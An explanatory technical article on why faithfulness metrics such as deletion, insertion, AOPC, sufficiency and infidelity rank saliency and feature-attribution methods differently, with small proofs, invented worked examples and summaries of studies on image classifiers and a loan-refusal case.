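# Why faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods differently

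## Attribution methods, removal tests and how rankings are compared

An attribution method gives each feature of an input (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) a number for how important it is to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers can draw these numbers over an image as a heatmap, or saliency map. Different methods often produce different maps for the same image, so researchers compare the methods with faithfulness metrics, which score how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does with the input.

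Two such metrics can rank the same methods differently. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) compared four methods by erasing pixels from small photographs. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last when they erased pixels starting with the most important, but first when they started with the least important.

This is a ranking conflict, in which different metrics order the same attribution methods differently on the same model and inputs. Later work has not eliminated such conflicts. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that rankings from different metrics do not usually agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the choice of metric then partly determines which explanation counts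 as faithful. This choice matters in practice because a US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and researchers at one bank have proposed taking those reasons from an attribution method.

### The attribution methods

A classifier turns an image x into a score for each class. Let f(x) be the score of the class in question, usually its probability, and let xᵢ be the value of feature i.

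Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in pixel xᵢ. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) note in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that this shows what would make the image more or less like a car, which is not quite the same as showing which parts of the image are evidence for a car. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, this is exactly the feature's term in the sum.

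Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from a reference input b, often a black image, to x, then multiplies the average by (xᵢ − bᵢ). Derivatives vary sharply from pixel to pixel, and SmoothGrad smooths this out by averaging the attributions of many copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad² squares each copy's attributions before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain Integrated Gradients and these three variants are the four methods in the conflict above.

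Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixels' scores add up to the output (exactly or nearly, depending on the rule). SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features from reference values to their actual values one by one, and credits each feature with the average change it causes over all possible orders of switching. An image has too many possible orders to try them all, so practical versions such as DeepSHAP approximate this average. Grad-CAM weights a convolutional network's internal feature maps by the average gradient of the class score and adds them up, which gives a coarse heatmap of regions.

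Occlusion and RISE use only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the output falls at each position. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of the image thousands of times. Each pixel's attribution is the average output over the trials that left that pixel visible.

Some of these methods, such as gradient saliency, give only positive numbers. Others, such as gradient times input and SHAP, give negative numbers to features that count against the class. For these methods, "least important" can mean either closest to zero or most negative, and the two meanings lead to different tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) treats the most negative pixels as the least relevant, whereas the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) orders features by magnitude when drawing its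 curves.

### A removal test, step by step

Most faithfulness metrics are based on the assumption that if the model relied on a feature, removing that feature should change the output. But an image classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so the tester has to replace the feature with other content. This replacement is the fill, which many papers call the baseline, the imputation or the occlusion strategy.

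Samek and colleagues set out the procedure in 2015. They divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and sorted the regions by attribution. They overwrote the top region with random colours, ran the classifier, recorded the class score and moved on to the next region. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the run ten times because random colours vary, and averaged the results over 5,040 images.

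Removing features from highest to lowest attribution is called "most relevant first" (MoRF), and a fast fall in the output counts as good. The reverse order is called "least relevant first" (LeRF), for which a slow fall counts as good.

The tester then reduces the curve to one number. Let x₀ be the original image, xₖ the image after k removal steps, and n the number of steps. The area over the perturbation curve is the average drop:

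AOPC = 1/(n + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, n

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two scores that are now most common. Deletion removes pixels in MoRF order until none are left, and measures the area under the curve:

Deletion = 1/n · Σ f(xₖ), summed over k = 1, …, n

Insertion runs the other way. The tester starts from an emptied image z₀, which contains only fill, and restores the pixels from the highest attribution down, so that zₖ is the image after k steps:

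Insertion = 1/n · Σ f(zₖ), summed over k = 1, …, n

As an invented example, suppose an image has four regions and the classifier's output starts at 0.9. Removing the regions in method A's order brings the output to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while method B's order brings it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Both end at the same value because the whole image has been removed by then. Deletion is 0.225 for A and 0.425 for B, and AOPC is 0.54 for A and 0.38 for B, so A scores better on both. The two metrics must rank the methods the same way when they use the same steps and fill, because each score then depends only on the average height of the curve, and f(x₀) is the same for every method.

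Insertion gives different information from deleting the top-ranked features first. Restoring only the top k features produces the same image as removing all the lower-ranked ones, provided both use the same fill. The insertion curve is then the least-relevant-first (LeRF) curve read backwards.

In practice, deletion and insertion usually use different fills. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They chose the blur because shapes pasted on a plain canvas create false evidence. For example, an oval patch can make the classifier predict a balloon. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) still follow this convention in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and call it the standard.

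No fill is neutral, because an image that is half black, for example, is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may mean little. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on a single ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The ranking changed when they changed only the fill, trying noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, shuffled pixels and others. Møller and colleagues saw no such change when they tried noise, zero and blur on another classifier, using insertion minus deletion as the score. But they compared only three methods, so the ranking had fewer ways to change.

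*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours a sharp map, whose first few patches already lower the output, while insertion favours a spread-out map, which restores more of the secondary evidence early. In its experiments, RISE did best on insertion, and the paper's own HSIC attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between masks and output, did best on deletion. A coarser grid of patches improved HSIC's insertion score and worsened its deletion score, as the explanation predicts. The paper prefers deletion because insertion starts far from any real image. Picard and colleagues later confirmed by measurement that most of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images.

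### Other families of metric

Researchers who work on text often skip the curve and remove one set of words. Let R be the k words with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop when R goes, and sufficiency is the drop when only R stays:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the words in R, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were enough. Some studies average each score over several sizes of R, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. The averaged comprehensiveness is closely related to AOPC.

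Faithfulness correlation uses the attribution values as well as their order. The tester draws many random sets S of the same size, replaces each set with fill, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the drop in output and the summed attributions of the set:

Faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [f(x) − f(x without S)] and [Σ aᵢ for i in S]

Here aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Tomsett and colleagues used a related score, called "faithfulness", that perturbs one pixel at a time.

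Infidelity is stricter. It treats the attributions as a forecast of how far the output will fall. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and squares the error of the forecast:

Infidelity = average over I of (Σ aᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Removal curves depend only on the order of the attributions, while faithfulness correlation and infidelity also depend on their values. Multiplying every attribution by ten changes infidelity but not the removal curves or faithfulness correlation. Changing attributions of 3, 2 and 1 to 100, 2 and 1 changes both infidelity and faithfulness correlation, but the removal curves stay the same because the order does. Møller and colleagues, whose attribution method produces an order but no meaningful magnitudes, use only metrics that test order.

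ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with out-of-distribution inputs by letting the model get used to them. The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, overwrites the top p% of pixels in each image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy:

ROAR(p) = accuracy of the new model on images without their top p% of pixels

A large loss of accuracy counts in the attribution method's favor, because it suggests that the erased pixels held information a classifier needs. The test requires training a new model for every attribution method and every p. It also evaluates the attributions on a different model from the one they explained. ROAD, a later variant, uses a fill that is harder to detect and skips the retraining.

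| Score | What the tester records | Better |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF order | average drop as top-ranked features go | high |
| AOPC, LeRF order | average drop as bottom-ranked features go | low |
| Deletion | area under the output curve as top-ranked features go | low |
| Insertion | area under the output curve as top-ranked features return | high |
| Comprehensiveness | drop without the top-ranked set | high |
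| Sufficiency | drop with only the top-ranked set | low |
| Faithfulness correlation | match between drops and summed attributions | high |
| Infidelity | squared error of the forecast drop | low |
| ROAR, MoRF order | accuracy of the retrained model | low |
| ROAR, LeRF order | accuracy of the retrained model | high |

These directions assume that the tester records the score of the original class or, for ROAR, accuracy. Some studies record other outputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the probability that the prediction flips to another class, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good.

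### From scores to a ranking

To rank attribution methods, the tester computes the chosen metric's score for each method on each input, averages over the inputs and sorts the methods by their averages. The usual measure of agreement between two metrics' rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The table below shows the calculation for five methods with invented scores.

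| Method | Deletion | Rank | Insertion | Rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 0.12 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0.18 | 4 | 0.62 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.21 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Low deletion earns a good rank and so does high insertion. The squared differences add up to 10. For m methods without ties the formula is

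ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. That looks like moderate agreement, yet the two metrics have different winners. It is also weak evidence of any agreement at all. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 27 correlate with a given order at 0.5 or more, so pure chance produces such a value more than one time in five.

The same formula gives −0.4 for the conflict at the start of this section. The order under MoRF was Integrated Gradients, VarGrad, SmoothGrad², SmoothGrad, and under LeRF it was SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad², VarGrad. The rankings can also agree. In the 2018 paper that introduced deletion and insertion, the two scores put Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) in the same order on both classifiers tested, a correlation of 1.

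Papers differ in how they rank methods. Rong and colleagues rank their eight methods separately at each share of removed pixels and correlate those ranks, rather than reducing each curve to an area. A method that starts well and ends badly therefore gets several ranks in the same test.

### Conflicts on average and conflicts on one image

Two metrics can rank methods differently on average even when they agree on every image. In another example with invented numbers, method A beats method B on the first image by 0.30 on deletion and 0.05 on insertion, while B beats A on the second image by 0.10 on deletion and 0.20 on insertion. The metrics agree on each image, but averaged over the two, A leads by 0.10 on deletion and B leads by 0.075 on insertion. Two metrics can also contradict each other on many images and still give the same order on average, because the contradictions cancel out.

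Shanklin and colleagues define two metrics as conflicting if, for some model and some input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so one example is enough to show a conflict. Most experiments instead compare averages over hundreds or thousands of images. ROAR can only be compared this way, because it has no score for a single image.

Average scores help someone choose a method for a whole system, but they are less useful to a doctor looking at one scan. Tomsett and colleagues, whose MoRF and LeRF averages ranked the methods in opposite orders, also checked whether a single metric ranks methods the same way from one image to the next. They measured this over 10,000 images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and researchers commonly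 treat anything under about 0.65 as unreliable.

That was one small classifier in 2019, but researchers still usually report averages. In 2026, Møller and colleagues averaged over 1,000 images and added a paired test, which compares two methods image by image. On ResNet50, their own method averaged 0.607 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.568 for RISE. The comparison with RISE was the only one on that model that they did not report as highly significant.

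## Proofs of when two scores must agree and when they can conflict

Under certain conditions, two removal scores must rank all attribution methods in the same order. If their rankings conflict, at least one of those conditions does not hold.

To state the conditions, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and fill replaces all the others. With all n features in S this is f(x), and with none it is f(z₀), the output for pure fill. Let Tₖ be the k features with the highest attributions. After k steps the curves have these values:

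Deletion (MoRF order): v(all features except Tₖ)

Insertion: v(Tₖ)

LeRF: v(Tₙ₋ₖ)

The algebra is simplest if each score is the average over all n + 1 points of its curve, from k = 0 to k = n. The value at k = 0 is the same for every method, so including it changes no ranking.

### Two identities

The first identity puts into symbols the point that, with the same fill, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards:

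LeRF(k) = v(Tₙ₋ₖ) = Insertion(n − k)

The two areas are therefore equal. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) also observe, in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, that the area does not depend on which end the tester starts from.

This needs a fill that depends only on which features are missing. Zero, the mean and a blurred copy of the image all qualify. Fresh random noise qualifies only on average, and a fill that builds on the previous step's fill does not qualify. The tester also has to run both curves to the end. A LeRF curve that stops early, as Samek and colleagues' curves did, matches only the last part of the insertion curve.

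Møller and colleagues state the identity as "insertion area = 1 − deletion area". Their formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first, so it describes LeRF. The usual deletion score removes the highest-ranked features first, and it agrees with insertion only under a further condition.

That condition is additivity. Suppose that restoring feature i always raises the output by the same amount gᵢ, whichever other features are present:

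v(S) = f(z₀) + Σ gᵢ, summed over i in S

At step k the insertion curve contains the amounts for the top k features and the deletion curve contains all the rest. Together they contain every feature once:

Deletion(k) + Insertion(k) = f(x) + f(z₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on the attribution, so if method A's average deletion score is 0.1 lower than method B's, its average insertion score must be 0.1 higher. AOPC in MoRF order is f(x) minus the deletion average, and AOPC in LeRF order is f(x) minus the insertion average, so all four scores rank the methods the same way. The same rule holds for comprehensiveness and sufficiency on sets of equal size, because they add up to f(x) − f(z₀).

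The margins match on every input, so averaging over inputs cannot produce a conflict either. Full curves that follow the same order can therefore conflict only if features interact, the curves use different fills, or the test changes the model, as ROAR does by retraining it.

Two scores can conflict more easily when they are taken at a single share of removed features. For example, Rong and colleagues compare the two removal orders at 10%. One test depends on which features a method ranks in its top tenth, and the other on which it ranks in its bottom tenth. A method can get one group right and the other wrong even if the model is additive.

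### How interactions break the second identity

Features interact when the effect of one depends on whether another is present. Hama and colleagues split v into the effects of single features and extra terms for sets of interacting features. The extra term for a pair counts only while both features are present. It therefore appears on the insertion curve once the tester has restored both, and disappears from the deletion curve as soon as the tester removes either one.

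In one of their examples, features 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but features 1 and 2 partly duplicate each other. If the overlap is 1.5, the two together are worth 3.5 instead of 5. The order 1, 3, 2 then scores better on insertion than 1, 2, 3 (2.875 against 2.75), because once feature 1 is restored, feature 3 adds 1 and feature 2 adds only 0.5. But the order 1, 2, 3 scores better on deletion (2.125 against 2.375, where lower is better), because once feature 1 is removed, feature 2 no longer has a duplicate and is worth its full 2.

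The exact Shapley values of the three features are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so SHAP computed exactly would win on deletion and lose on insertion. Hama and colleagues do not treat this as a fault in either the Shapley value or the insertion score, since the two give interactions different weights.

Interactions can also come from the choice of output. A logistic regression adds up contributions to the log-odds and then converts the sum to a probability, so it is additive in log-odds but not in probability. A contribution changes the probability less when the probability is already close to 1. Suppose three features contribute 4, 2 and 1 to the log-odds, and an input made entirely of fill values gives a probability of 0.5. Method A ranks the features in the order 4, 1, 2, and method B ranks them in the order 2, 4, 1.

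| Recorded output | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Probability | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.844 |

A does better than B on both tests in log-odds, as the identity requires. In probability, A does better on insertion and B does better on deletion. The tests can disagree here because both orders are flawed. Hama and colleagues prove that for logistic regression the Shapley order has the largest insertion area even in probability, and the same order (4, 2, 1) is also best for deletion. Two scores can therefore agree on the best attribution but disagree about which of two imperfect ones is better, and benchmarks usually have to compare imperfect ones.

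### A four-feature counterexample

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if they conflict, meaning that for some model and input they rank two explanations in strictly opposite orders. They use a single small model to prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

The model has four features, each either on or off, and filling a feature means turning it off. With all four on, the score is 20. Turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the score is 1 for {1,2}, 7 for {2,3}, 6 for {3,4} and 5 for {1,4}. With one feature on, or none, the score is 0.

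The three attributions are (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3). Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-ranked features of each. For the first attribution, these are features 1 and 2. Keeping only them gives a score of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves features 3 and 4, which give a score of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the actual drop in score when that feature alone is turned off. The first attribution matches those drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0.

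The model's values also determine the deletion and insertion curves, whose averages are in the last two columns.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

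Each of the first three metrics ranks a different method first. Deletion and insertion rank the methods in opposite orders (a rank correlation of −1), although they use the same fill.

The conflict comes from features 3 and 4. Turning off either one lowers the output by only 2 or 1, but turning off both lowers it by 19, because each can largely substitute for the other. This version of infidelity never turns off two features together, so its score cannot reflect this dependence. Comprehensiveness does turn off both, and it gives the highest rank to the attribution that selects them.

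The model is not pathological, because turning a feature on never lowers the model's score, and dividing all its values by 20 turns them into valid probabilities without changing any ranking.

The example also limits a more optimistic theorem. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that one attribution can be the best possible under ten metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and a correlation-based form of infidelity. The proof assumes that an attribution exists for which removing a set of features with a larger total attribution always changes the output at least as much as removing a set with a smaller total.

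The four-feature model has no ideal attribution. Removing feature 2 alone lowers the output more than removing feature 4 alone (3 against 1), so feature 2 needs the higher attribution. But removing features 3 and 4 lowers it more than removing features 2 and 3 (19 against 15), and since feature 3 is in both pairs, feature 4 needs the higher attribution. No attribution can meet both conditions. In practice, Guo and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the ideal as closely as it can. Even where the ideal exists, their theorem covers only the best attribution, and the logistic example shows that the two scores can still rank imperfect attributions differently.

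### Scores that depend on the attribution values

Even when a model is additive, scores that use the size of the attributions can conflict with scores that use only their order. Take a linear model with weights 3, 2 and 1 and an input of all ones, so that zeroing the features one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (30, 20, 10) has the right order but the wrong scale, while (2, 3, 1) has nearly the right values but swaps the first two features. Lower is better on both deletion and infidelity. The first attribution does better on deletion, at 2.5 against 2.75, but the second does far better on infidelity, at 0.67 against 378.

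Infidelity can also conflict with itself, because the tester chooses how to perturb the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced the metric and worked out which attribution minimises it under different perturbations:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change to one feature | the gradient |
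| Setting one feature at a time to zero | occlusion, after multiplying by the input |
| Setting random groups of features to zero, with Shapley weights | the Shapley value, after multiplying by the input |

On a curved function these are three different attributions, so changing the perturbation can change which one scores best. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since one formula covers several existing methods and suggests new ones. But an infidelity score means little unless the tester also reports the perturbation.

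Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn the same idea into a general theorem. They treat an attribution as a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the real model over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. They show that eight common methods, including SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use.

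Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. By the theorem, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has a worst-case error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. So no explanation is best everywhere, unless the real model is as simple as the explanation, in which case d is zero and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

The proof relies on a neighbourhood built to contain an input where the explanation fails, but a tester might never choose that neighbourhood. The results of Yeh and colleagues are more relevant to practice because they concern perturbations that researchers use.

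### Different fills on a linear model

Picard and colleagues isolate the effect of the fill by studying a linear model without interactions, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. They prove two propositions about which methods achieve the lowest possible deletion score.

In a linear model with a zero fill, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. An early removal affects more of the curve than a late one, so the best order removes the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE all give this order, so all four are optimal.

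The second proposition covers a fill that adds random noise to the feature instead of erasing it. The size of the change then depends on the weight wᵢ but not on the value xᵢ. Picard and colleagues conclude that the optimal methods in this case are saliency (by which they mean the signed gradient) and SmoothGrad, which is identical to saliency on a linear model.

The second proof has a sign error. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so on average it raises feature i by ½ and the output by ½wᵢ. Removing the features with the largest weights first therefore raises the output as fast as possible, which gives the worst deletion score, not the best. The conclusion holds if the fill lowers each feature by the same average amount. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score.

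The gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite orders. For example, a linear model with weights (5, 1, 2) and b = 0 outputs 6 on the input (0.2, 3, 1) before any features are removed. Removing features from largest to smallest gradient gives the order 1, 3, 2. Gradient times input gives the features values of 1, 3 and 2, so the removal order is 2, 3, 1, the reverse of the gradient's order.

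| Fill | Deletion, gradient order | Deletion, gradient times input order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowers each feature by 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Raises each feature by ½ (the published noise, on average) | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Gradient times input scores best with the zero fill but not with the fill that lowers every feature. With the noise as published, it scores best again, which contradicts the proposition. The corrected result still supports the paper's main point that, even on the simplest possible model, the choice of fill alone can determine which method scores best.

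The corrected argument extends to any fixed replacement values. In a linear model, replacing feature i's value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). This equals the feature's Integrated Gradients attribution when r is the reference input, so that method is guaranteed a perfect score if the tester uses the same values to remove features and as the reference input.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree when they use different fills. Suppose deletion uses zero, as is usual, but insertion starts from an input with every feature lowered by 1. Gradient times input then wins deletion by 2.5 to 3.5 and loses insertion by 1.0 to 3.0. If both tests used the same fill, the second identity would force them to agree. That guarantee is lost under the common practice of using a black fill for one test and a blurred fill for the other, even for models without interactions.

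On real images, the fill that replaces deleted pixels can change the scores a great deal. In 2022, Hama and colleagues tested one saliency map of an albatross photograph and got a deletion score of 0.27 with black, 0.37 with white, 0.66 with the mean and 0.98 with a blurred copy. A single map cannot show a change in ranking, but the image experiments of Picard and colleagues did show one.

### Whether the metrics test the same claim

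If metrics can disagree without any error in the calculations, it is not obvious that one of them must be wrong. Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the disagreement. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error.

The paper argues that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but that a list of important features can be read as different claims about the model. One is that the output depended on those features, which comprehensiveness, AOPC and deletion test by removing or altering them. Another is that those features were enough to support the output, which sufficiency and insertion test by keeping them. A third is that the attribution values predict how much the output will change, which infidelity and faithfulness correlation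 test.

The paper illustrates the difference with a refused loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice to the applicant that can name two reasons names delinquency and inquiries.

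An alternative notice names credit history and delinquency. Changing the two named factors to those of an approved applicant lowers the log-odds by 7 for this notice and by 5.5 for the Shapley notice, so the alternative scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the two named factors retains 3 for the alternative and 5.5 for the Shapley notice, so the Shapley notice scores better on sufficiency. An applicant who wants to know what to correct has reason to care about comprehensiveness, since fixing the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4. Sufficiency matters more to someone asking which factors would count heavily against the applicant even without the others.

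Hama and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar view, that deletion and insertion can give conflicting results that are both correct because they answer different questions. An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's prediction by altering a few pixels. Deletion towards such an altered image would show that the prediction depends on few pixels, while insertion into a blurred image might show that it depends on many.

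This account is more convincing for the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency than for conflicts over the fill. In the loan example the fill has a meaning, because the notice compares the applicant with someone who was approved. But a doctor or an engineer examining a scan would not have one question that calls for black pixels and another that calls for grey. If the two fills produce different rankings, the more likely explanation is that the model reacts to the fill itself, which is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether changing the fill changes the question or only introduces measurement error.

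The proofs also cannot establish how common conflicts are, which has to be measured on trained models. Shanklin and colleagues built their four-feature model specifically to produce conflicts. Deletion and insertion with the same fill can conflict only if the model has interactions, but the two metrics may still give the same ranking on a trained network with many interactions.

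## Several scores applied to the same saliency maps on one classifier

The simplest way to look for ranking conflicts on a trained model is to compute one set of saliency maps and score it in several ways. The classifier, the images and the maps stay fixed, so any change in the ranking must come from the score.

Tomsett and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2019, using a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. This dataset contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

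They compared gradient saliency, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives no negative scores. They also included a Sobel edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Its maps often look like saliency maps, but it does not use the network, so a good faithfulness metric should rank it low.

Tomsett and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time, up to 100 of the 1,024 in each image, with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour. They recorded AOPC in both removal orders, and a faithfulness correlation based on 100 randomly chosen pixel positions.

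### The edge detector wins one of the tests

When the top-ranked pixels were removed first (MoRF), gradient times input did best with the removed pixels replaced by the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best with them replaced by random colours. Gradient saliency and deep Taylor decomposition did equally well with the average colour, but saliency did better with random colours.

When the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first (LeRF), both fills gave the same ranking, the opposite of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst. The edge detector came last on faithfulness correlation under both fills, but the average score was close to zero for every method, and the fill again changed the order of the other methods.

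A map that contains no information about the classifier scored at least as well on LeRF as maps computed from it, so on this network LeRF was partly measuring something other than faithfulness.

However, both curves stopped after about a tenth of the pixels, and such partial curves can conflict even on an additive model, so the reversal does not prove that the network's features interact.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether two scores rise and fall together from image to image. The table gives the Spearman correlation across all test images for each method after 100 removals. The fill is the average colour in every row except the last, which compares the two fills.

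| Pair of scores | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness correlation, LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF, LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with each fill | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign. If they correlated the raw scores, the correlation of 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that it tends to do badly under LeRF on the images where it does well under MoRF.

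A likely reason is that the network loses confidence in some images whichever pixels the tester removes. This would also explain why the MoRF scores of different attribution methods rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67. If so, the slightly negative values in the second row are weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a sign of inconsistency.

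These correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether two metrics would rank the methods the same way. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also correlates metrics within each method and averages over the methods, so fragile images could affect its figures too.

The edge detector also made the metrics look more consistent across images than they were, because its rank changed little from one image to the next. Without it, the highest Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.48 to 0.37.

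### Two explanations for the reversal

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that an edge-like map gives low attributions to flat regions such as sky, so LeRF removes them first. Replacing part of a plain background with the average colour destroys little information, so the output hardly falls and the map gets a good score.

The same fill works against edge-like maps under MoRF. Painting all the pixels along an edge one colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its shape visible. Random colours break up the shape, and with them both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better on MoRF, as this explanation predicts.

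The second cause is negative attributions. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative values to pixels that supposedly count against the class. LeRF removed these pixels first, and both methods then did worse than a random order.

If the attributions are right, removing evidence against the class should raise the output. But the network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images. The output could barely rise on those images, while any damage from the fill could still lower it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, both methods did better than random.

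Both explanations fit the data, but the study did not isolate either. Images with low confidence may differ from the rest in other ways. A more direct test would repeat LeRF with the pixels sorted by the absolute value of their attributions, so that strongly negative pixels no longer go first. The scores also depended on the class. For example, maps of frogs did better than average under MoRF and worse than average under LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues did not determine why.

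They also suspected that the altered images were too unlike the training data for the network's output to mean much. To follow this up, Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet50 classifiers on five datasets, adding masked or blurred images like those in the tests, images with small adversarial changes, or both. Some versions also used a training loss that discourages overconfidence.

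They then ranked 12 attribution methods with eight metrics and, like Tomsett and colleagues, measured how well the rankings agreed across images. The changes could make the rankings significantly more consistent, though the gain depended on the metric, the dataset and the methods. This supports the view that unfamiliar inputs cause some of the inconsistency. It does not show that different metrics agreed more with each other. The retrained classifier is also a different model from the one a user might want to explain.

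### Eleven fills on two larger classifiers

Picard and colleagues examined the fill much more thoroughly. Their 11 fills included noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with its frequency components scrambled. They tested the ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

The deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill for both classifiers. The insertion ranking hardly changed on the ResNet50 (14,000 explanations) and changed slightly on the transformer (6,000 explanations and nine fills). Picard and colleagues call these rankings stable or unstable but give no rank correlation, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

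They argue that insertion's stability, which seems to favour it, is misleading. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the classifier by its distance to the nearest training image, computed on the classifier's internal features. They then identified the steps that produced 80% of the area under each curve. For deletion, these were a few early steps on images close to normal, while for insertion they were mostly steps on out-of-distribution images.

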